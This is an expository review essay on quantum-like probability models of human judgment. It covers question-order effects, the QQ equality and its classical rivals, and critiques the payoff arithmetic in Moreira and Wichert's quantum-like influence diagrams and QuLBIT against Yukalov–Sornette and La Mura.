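Moreira and Wichert define a quantum model as one with complex amplitudes. Busemeyer and Bruza's side can reply that this is the wrong defining feature. For Wang and Busemeyer, classical and quantum theory differ in what counts as an event. Classical events are sets, so "A and B" is the same set as "B and A". Quantum events are directions or planes in a space, and projections onto them do not commute, meaning that the result depends on the order of the projections. Wang and Busemeyer's Clinton and Gore illustration uses only real numbers.

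On this view, Moreira and Wichert's classical model is the quantum model under another name. As a point about probability, the reply is sound. 

The real-number version still has the cross term sin 2φ √(s₀s₁) and still violates the law of total probability. Moreira and Wichert write that real numbers never produce interference terms, but their formula for the first answer to B contains one.

### Whose angle is φ?

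Busemeyer and Bruza treat φ as a measure of how similar two questions are. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, take a smaller rotation to mean that the questions are less incompatible, so the order effects are smaller. An advantage of this reading is that a survey with three questions could refute it, because in the flat model the angle between questions A and B and the angle between B and C together determine the angle between A and C.

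Moreira and Wichert proposed a "relativistic" reading instead. Each person represents their answers on their own axes without knowing how those axes are oriented, and φ is the rotation from one person's axes to another's. It reflects ignorance of the personal frame of reference and uncertainty about the world and the context of the questions.

Differences between people cannot produce an order effect by themselves. If one person uses the same axes for Clinton and for Gore, the projections commute and the order doesn't matter, no matter how far those axes are rotated from another person's. An order effect requires one person to use different axes for the two questions, and Busemeyer and Bruza were describing the angle between those axes. Moreira and Wichert's mention of context may be meant to cover this, but they don't work it out.

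A more modest version, in which the angle between the questions varies from person to person, is harder to dismiss. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues say that their test covers it, because an equation that is true of each person is true of the average. But survey percentages are a different kind of average, because only people who said yes to A count towards "yes to B after yes to A". Suppose half the population would say yes to A and has both questions on the same axes, while the other half would say no to A and has them 45 degrees apart. In a survey, "yes" would follow "yes" 100% of the time and "no" would follow "no" only 50% of the time, although the equation holds for every individual. Personal angles could therefore save the flat model, but they would add a parameter for each person that a two-question poll cannot measure.

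### The QQ equality

The best argument for the projection model is a prediction with no adjustable numbers. In the model, Clinton's rating changes by the following amount when his question moves from first place to second:

2 Pr(yes to Gore, then yes to Clinton) − 2h √(Pr(yes to Clinton) × Pr(yes to Gore))

The probabilities under the root are for questions asked first, and h measures how closely the two "yes" projections line up. For Gore, the first term has the names the other way round and the second term is unchanged. Subtracting one formula from the other removes h and leaves what Wang and Busemeyer call the QQ equality, for "quantum question":

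Pr(A yes, then B no) + Pr(A no, then B yes) = Pr(B yes, then A no) + Pr(B no, then A yes)

In other words, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both orders. This equality holds in any number of dimensions, with real or complex numbers, and for any mix of people, even if each person has different axes. Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and two laboratory experiments, counting only people who answered yes or no to both questions.

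| Questions | People | Different answers, first order, % | Different answers, reverse order, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 879 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 814 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Racial hostility, Gallup | 945 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | 224 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| Affirmative action, laboratory | 224 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Rose, Jackson | 968 | 34.2 | 19.1 |

The first two matches are very close. The laboratory samples were so small that gaps of 8 and 4 points were not statistically significant, so those two tests are weak. The Rose and Jackson poll clearly fails the test. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the background Gallup's interviewers gave before each question, about Rose's gambling and about Jackson taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. The derivation assumes that only the earlier question changes the context. Their explanation is reasonable, though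 the poll's results were already public when they offered it.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys, four from Gallup and 66 from the Pew Research Center, and reported strong support. Each survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The Rose and Jackson poll was not included.

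The evidence is less varied than the number 70 suggests. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues list 26 Pew surveys that asked about the president's performance and satisfaction with the country, and another 15 that asked about the two parties' leaders in Congress. In surveys with no order effect, the equality also holds under classical probability. Even so, few theories in psychology have made such an exact prediction that held up this well. A 2026 review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, says that results from perception and memory tasks also support the prediction.

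The equality cannot settle the dispute over complex numbers, because Moreira and Wichert's real-number model also implies it. They do not discuss the equality in their 2017 paper, although they list both the 2013 and the 2014 articles in its references.

### Classical accounts of the same equality

Wang and colleagues challenged others to use classical probability to explain the equality. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018) with a class of "repeat-choice" models.

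A simple case shows how repetition can produce order effects that satisfy the QQ equality. Suppose that everyone has a settled answer to each question, but that 40% of people, whatever their opinions, repeat their first answer to the second question. Only the other 60% can give two different answers, and they do so equally often in both orders, so the QQ equality holds exactly. Clinton's rating when asked about second becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 68 = 57%, and Gore's becomes 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 50 = 61%. The poll found 57% and 60%.

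This rule always moves the two ratings closer together, so it cannot produce the other three patterns without further assumptions. But it shows that the equality does not prove the presence of non-commuting projections. For Clinton and Gore, one classical parameter does better than the flat projection model can with any angle and phase.

Neither Busemeyer nor Bruza appears to have answered the 2017 paper in print. The most direct follow-up, *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021), cites it on whether order effects need quantum models and concludes that they don't. Its Bayesian model has fewer parameters than the quantum ones and allows order effects only when people's prior beliefs meet certain conditions. This is a stronger challenge than the real-number projection model because it uses ordinary classical probability.

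### Asking the first question again

A different objection came partly from proponents of quantum models. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, considered a person who answers a question about Clinton, then one about Gore, then the Clinton question again. We would expect the same answer about Clinton both times. In the projection model, however, answering about Gore moves the arrow onto one of Gore's axes and erases the earlier answer. If the axes are 45 degrees apart, the second answer about Clinton has a 50% chance of differing from the first. Khrennikov and colleagues proved that projections cannot produce both order effects and reliably repeated answers, and that a standard generalisation of them, positive-operator-valued measures, does not solve the problem.

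Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the quantum prediction that an intervening question makes the answer to a repeated question uncertain. They reported that the results supported the prediction, based on 325 participants and 12 sets of issues already known to show order effects. But a 2025 review, *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, still describes people as typically repeating their first answer with certainty.

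Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, found a way to model both order effects and memory of earlier answers. They used quantum instruments, which are more general rules for how a measurement changes a state and can keep a record of the answer. Busemeyer had moved in the same direction by 2025, when he, Ozawa and colleagues published *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*. They accept that the projection rule cannot account for both effects together, and they compare three newer measurement models on a set of order-effect findings.

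Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, showed that the QQ equality can fail when more general positive-operator-valued measures replace projections. They could recover the original model by enlarging the context of the questions, but the equality no longer follows from quantum measurement alone.

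## Adding utilities: the influence diagrams of 2018 to 2020 and after

The quantum-like networks estimate how likely someone is to defect, but they do not include the payoffs. Moreira and Wichert added these in 2018. Their example was a doctor who knows how often each treatment succeeds but still has to choose one for the patient. They also hoped to show that interference could make cooperating the action with the highest expected utility.

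### The 2018 diagram

The quantum-like influence diagram keeps the circles, rectangle and diamond of Howard and Matheson's influence diagram, but the tables in its circles hold amplitudes instead of probabilities. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs two circles, which in the earlier networks represented the opponent's move and the player's own move. Moreira and Wichert relabelled them as the player's initial strategy and attitude to risk. On this reading, a risk-averse player finds it safe to defect, and a risk-seeking player is willing to cooperate.

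The numbers in the tables did not change, but the 97% defection rate among players who knew that the other had defected now represents the probability that a player whose strategy is to defect is risk-averse. Shafir and Tversky did not measure anyone's attitude to risk. The payoffs still depend on the other player's move, which no longer has its own circle in the diagram.

For the risk-averse case, the classical calculation multiplies each payoff by its joint probability:

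defect: 0.485 × 30 + 0.42 × 85 = 50.25

cooperate: 0.485 × 25 + 0.42 × 75 = 43.63

The risk-seeking case contributes another 7.25 and 6.38, which brings the totals to the usual 57.5 and 50.

Amplitudes cause a difficulty here. Born's rule converts between amplitudes and probabilities, but each term above is a probability times a payoff, and a payoff has no amplitude. Moreira and Wichert therefore made two separate lists. One contains the two joint probabilities and the interference term. The other contains the two payoffs and, to match the interference term, their product. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives

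value of an action = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) cos θ × U₁U₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the joint probabilities, and U₁ and U₂ are what the action pays if the other player defects or cooperates. At θ = π/2 the last term vanishes and the classical values return. At θ = 2.8151, the phase fitted to the observed 63%, the interference term is −0.855, and the values are

defect: 50.25 − 0.855 × 30 × 85 ≈ −2,130

cooperate: 43.63 − 0.855 × 25 × 75 ≈ −1,559

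Since −1,559 is the larger number, the diagram recommends cooperating. The risk-seeking case gives the same recommendation, with about −160 for defecting and −117 for cooperating. (The paper prints the last figure without its minus sign.)

Moreira and Wichert repeated the calculation for Li and Taplin's seven games, fitting a phase to each. Some of their published entries contain errors. For example, they seem to have used Game 6's payoffs for Game 5. The values below are for the risk-averse case and come from applying the formula to the payoffs they list.

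| Game | Payoffs for defecting | Payoffs for cooperating | θ | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating | Defected without knowing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 30, 85 | 25, 75 | 2.815 | −2,130 | −1,559 | 63 |
| Li and Taplin 1 | 30, 85 | 25, 75 | 3.017 | −1,730 | −1,267 | 60 |
| Li and Taplin 2 | 73, 85 | 25, 75 | 3.076 | −4,787 | −1,427 | 63 |
| Li and Taplin 3 | 30, 85 | 25, 36 | 2.805 | −2,076 | −723 | 87 |
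| Li and Taplin 4 | 80, 85 | 78, 83 | 3.231 | −5,462 | −5,199 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin 5 | 43, 85 | 10, 46 | 2.852 | −2,689 | −324 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin 6 | 30, 60 | 10, 33 | 1.571 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 80 |
| Li and Taplin 7 | 30, 60 | 10, 33 | 3.781 | −1,116 | −195 | 77 |

Cooperation wins in every game except Game 6. Game 6 differs because its observed rate happens to equal the classical average, so the fitted phase is π/2 and there is no interference. Moreira and Wichert attribute the exception to the lack of a sure-thing principle violation in Game 6, but they also class Games 3 and 7 as showing no violation, and cooperation wins in both.

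The last column shows a bigger problem. The quantum-like diagram picks a single action, and in seven of the eight games most players rejected that action. The classical diagram picks defection, which most players chose in all eight games.

### Why cooperation wins

Moreira and Wichert change the expected utility formula itself, although they write that they keep it in its classical form and change only the probabilities that go into it. Defecting always has the higher expected utility in Shafir and Tversky's game if both actions use the same probabilities, as they do here, so interference in those probabilities cannot make cooperation the better choice. The result reverses because their formula multiplies payoffs together, which classical expected utility does not do.

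A few calculations that are not in the 2018 paper show how the product of payoffs produces this result. The values are not averages, because payoffs between 25 and 85 cannot average −2,130. Defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the product of its payoffs (2,550) is larger than the product for cooperating (1,875), and negative interference lowers its value more. Almost any phase that lowers the probability of defecting would have given the same result, since cooperation overtakes defection once θ exceeds π/2 by about 0.011 radians, which is less than one degree.

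Dividing all the payoffs by 100, as if converting cents to dollars, changes the choice from cooperation to defection. At the fitted phase, defecting is then worth 0.284 and cooperating 0.276, and defecting is worth more at every other phase too. A change of unit should never alter a choice, but it does here because the first two terms of the formula are in points and the last is in points squared.

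Moving the zero point of the payoffs also matters, though it makes no difference in ordinary expected utility. Lowering every payoff by 80 points changes the values at the fitted phase to 192 for defecting and −264 for cooperating.

The units are easy to correct. The interference term contains the square root of a product of probabilities, so the natural factor to multiply it by is the square root of the product of the payoffs, which is again in points. With this change, however, defecting is worth 7.1 at the fitted phase and cooperating 6.6. Defecting is again worth more at every phase, so the correction removes the result that the diagram was built to produce.

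### QuLBIT

Moreira, Hammes and colleagues (2020) presented a second version of the diagram in *QuLBIT*, an open-source framework whose name stands for "Quantum-Like Bayesian Inference Technologies". They accepted a common complaint about quantum models of cognition, that extra parameters let the models fit data without explaining it, and offered a way to interpret those parameters.

QuLBIT represents the network as a density matrix, a four-by-four table made by multiplying the vector of four joint amplitudes by its conjugate transpose. The diagonal entries are the classical joint probabilities, and the other entries contain the interference terms. The scores for defecting and cooperating are the sums of the entries that belong to each action, and each action has its own phase, θ_D or θ_C. Like the older networks, QuLBIT then rescales the scores to add up to one, a step that Wichert and colleagues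 had criticised earlier that year.

For the expected utility of cooperating, the paper prints

EU(cooperate) = (100 cos θ_C + 137.121) / (cos θ_C + 13.0288 cos θ_D + 14.4338)

If we multiply the top and bottom by 0.0693, the bottom becomes the total of the two scores and the top becomes 100 times the score for cooperating. The expression therefore equals 100 × Pr(cooperate), where 100 is the sum of the two payoffs, 25 and 75.

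This formula passes the unit test, because the payoffs no longer multiply each other. But it adds the payoffs from two outcomes that cannot both happen, then multiplies the sum by the chance that the player takes the action. Expected utility multiplies each payoff by the chance of the outcome that produces it. Under QuLBIT's formula, an action gains value simply because people often choose it.

At the observed rates for the 1992 game, defecting is worth 115 × 0.63 ≈ 72 and cooperating 100 × 0.37 = 37, the reverse of the 2018 result. Without interference, the formula gives 104 and 9.5 rather than the classical 57.5 and 50.

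The printed equation for defecting is

EU(defect) = (115 cos θ_D + 115.02) / (0.131 cos θ_C + cos θ_D + 1.132)

The second equation has the same form, 115 × Pr(defect), but its constants match the defection rates in Li and Taplin's Game 3 (90% and 86.67%) rather than Shafir and Tversky's (97% and 84%). The payoff table is attributed to Shafir and Tversky, but it gives 36 points for mutual cooperation, the figure Moreira and Wichert had listed for Game 3, instead of the 75 in Shafir and Tversky's game. The two equations therefore describe different experiments, and their values are not comparable.

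### A map of rationality

Moreira and colleagues plotted the two expected utilities against the two phases and divided the resulting "belief space" into regions. In the classical region, defecting clearly has the higher value, interference is small, and they assume the player feels little uncertainty. In the suboptimal region, the values are close, but the player still defects because there are too few cues to switch. In the irrational region, cooperating has the higher value, which they attribute to extreme uncertainty and wishful thinking. They expect players to leave this region soon, since game theory predicts that players will settle on defecting.

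The map provides terms for describing phases, but it is a weak explanation of anyone's beliefs. The phases come from people's choices or from a rule for predicting those choices, and nobody measured how uncertain the players felt. Asking players how confident they were, or timing their decisions, could test whether the map's regions correspond to anything psychological.

The players in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, who defected 63% of the time, also fall outside the irrational region that was supposed to account for them. With the experiment's data in both equations, cooperating has the higher value only when the probability of defecting is below 46.5%. With equal phases, this means a θ within about 0.22 of π.

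Some of the map's terms come from the theory of resource rationality, which members of the group had criticised a year earlier. Lieder and Griffiths, who proposed the theory, explain many biases as the result of sensible shortcuts taken by a mind with limited time and computing power. Moreira, Fell and colleagues (2019) proposed a quantum-like framework as an alternative in their commentary on this work, *Towards a Quantum-Like Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making*. They said it could accommodate several of the same biases without relying heavily on heuristics or making assumptions about the mind's computational resources.

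Their case rested on interference and contextuality. Contextuality means that the answers to one question, asked under different conditions, cannot always be treated as values of a single random variable, so there may be no joint probability distribution that covers all the conditions. Lieder and Griffiths's theory uses a distribution over the results of a mental shortcut in different environments, and in the commentary Moreira and colleagues ask whether such a distribution always exists. They call this application of contextuality "theoretically speculative". They cite experiments on contextuality in human choices but do not derive any particular bias from their framework.

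The two theories may not compete. A quantum model specifies how a mind combines probabilities, while resource rationality concerns whether a way of combining them is worth the effort. Someone could accept both, and the 2020 QuLBIT paper listed resource rationality as one of the forms of rationality in its belief space.

The fullest account of the diagrams is *Quantum-like influence diagrams for decision-making* (Moreira, Tiwari and colleagues, including Bruza and Wichert), a 21-page article published in *Neural Networks* in July 2020. According to its abstract, the model can predict the choice probabilities found in different experiments and identify decisions that seem optimal to the person making them but are irrational by the standard of expected utility. It could also be used in decision support for economics and finance. The method is described there, as in the 2018 paper, as using interference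 to influence the probabilities in the expected utility calculation. The abstract does not give the formula, so it is unclear from the abstract alone whether the article's version passes the unit test or returns the classical values when there is no interference.

### Other ways to combine utility and interference

Moreira and Wichert compared their separate lists of probabilities and payoffs to a split made by Yukalov and Sornette, but the two work differently. In *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), Yukalov and Sornette define the probability of choosing an option as the sum of a utility factor and an attraction factor. The utility factor is the option's expected utility divided by the total for all the options. The attraction factor is the interference, which represents feelings and biases and which they set at one quarter on average.

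In one example, Yukalov and Sornette compare an 8/9 chance of winning 4 with a 1/9 chance of winning 40. The expected utilities are 32/9 and 40/9, so the utility factors are 4/9 and 5/9. When people chose between the lotteries, 71% took the safer one, so its attraction factor was 0.71 − 0.44 ≈ 0.27. When people priced the lotteries for sale, only 33% valued the safer one more highly, and its attraction factor was −0.11. Yukalov and Sornette point out that the prizes can be in dollars, euros or francs because the unit cancels in the division, a property the 2018 diagram lacks.

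Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They derive an inequality that should hold whenever preferences reverse in this way, and report that it held for all 16 pairs of lotteries in a larger data set. But they had calculated each attraction factor by subtracting the utility factor from the observed choice rate. With factors calculated this way, the inequality only restates that the preferences reversed, so it could not have failed.

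The quarter rule has had some support, but it can fail. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) examined 224 decision tasks in which the two options had equal utility factors. The average attraction factor of the riskier option was −0.29, so people chose it about 21% of the time, close to the 25% that the rule predicts. The rule fits the Prisoner's Dilemma less well. If the utility factors come from the payoffs, defecting has a factor of 57.5/107.5, or 53%. Adding or subtracting a quarter gives 78% or 28%, but the observed defection rate was 63%.

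La Mura (2008), in *Projective Expected Utility*, took a different approach, with a formula that closely resembles the one in the 2018 diagram:

value = Σ pᵢUᵢᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ √(pᵢpⱼ) Uᵢⱼ

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. In the second, each Uᵢⱼ is a premium or discount that the person attaches to an even chance of outcomes i and j, compared with the average of the two. It is a utility measured in the same units as the others, not a product of payoffs. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to the utility of every outcome, therefore leaves the preferences unchanged.

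La Mura uses the formula to explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but they also prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. No assignment of ordinary utilities fits both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with the chances of winning multiplied by four. La Mura gives $4,000 a utility of 13, $3,000 a utility of 10 and nothing a utility of 0, with a discount of 1 for mixing either prize with the risk of winning nothing:

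- 20% chance of $4,000: 0.2 × 13 − 2√(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.8
- 25% chance of $3,000: 0.25 × 10 − 2√(0.25 × 0.75) = 1.63
- 80% chance of $4,000: 0.8 × 13 − 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 9.6
- $3,000 for certain: 10

The model reproduces both preferences. La Mura also shows that every finite game still has an equilibrium when the players have preferences of this kind.

Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, La Mura's formula could give the result Moreira and Wichert wanted, which is cooperation when the other player's move is unknown and defection when it is known. At even odds, cooperation wins if not knowing the move lowers the value of defecting by at least 7.5 points more than it lowers the value of cooperating. Once the player knows the move, there is no mixture left to discount, and defecting wins as usual. But the discounts still have to be justified. If they are derived from the choices that the theory is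 meant to explain, they are no better than a fitted phase.

Moreira and Wichert cited La Mura's theory in 2018 but did not adopt its premium term. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues published another alternative, *Quantum-like model of subjective expected utility*, the same year.

Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, drop the quantum part of Yukalov's theory but keep its utility and attraction factors. They add the two factors because psychologists generally treat emotion and reasoning as additive, and because the sum reduces to the utility factor when emotion plays no part. They also derive the quarter without quantum theory. A negative attraction factor can lie between zero and minus the utility factor. If nothing is known about the utility factor, they take it to be one half, and the midpoint of the range is then −1/4.

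Yukalov and Yukalova also object to quantum models of cognition in general. They argue that the brain is a classical object and therefore needs only a classical theory. Moreira, Busemeyer and Bruza can answer that they borrow only the mathematics and never claimed that the brain is not classical. Yukalov and Yukalova also object that quantum models have many parameters with no known values, and that fitting them to an experiment in order to explain the same experiment is "senseless". This objection is harder to answer, and the 2018 diagram is open to it because its phases are fitted.
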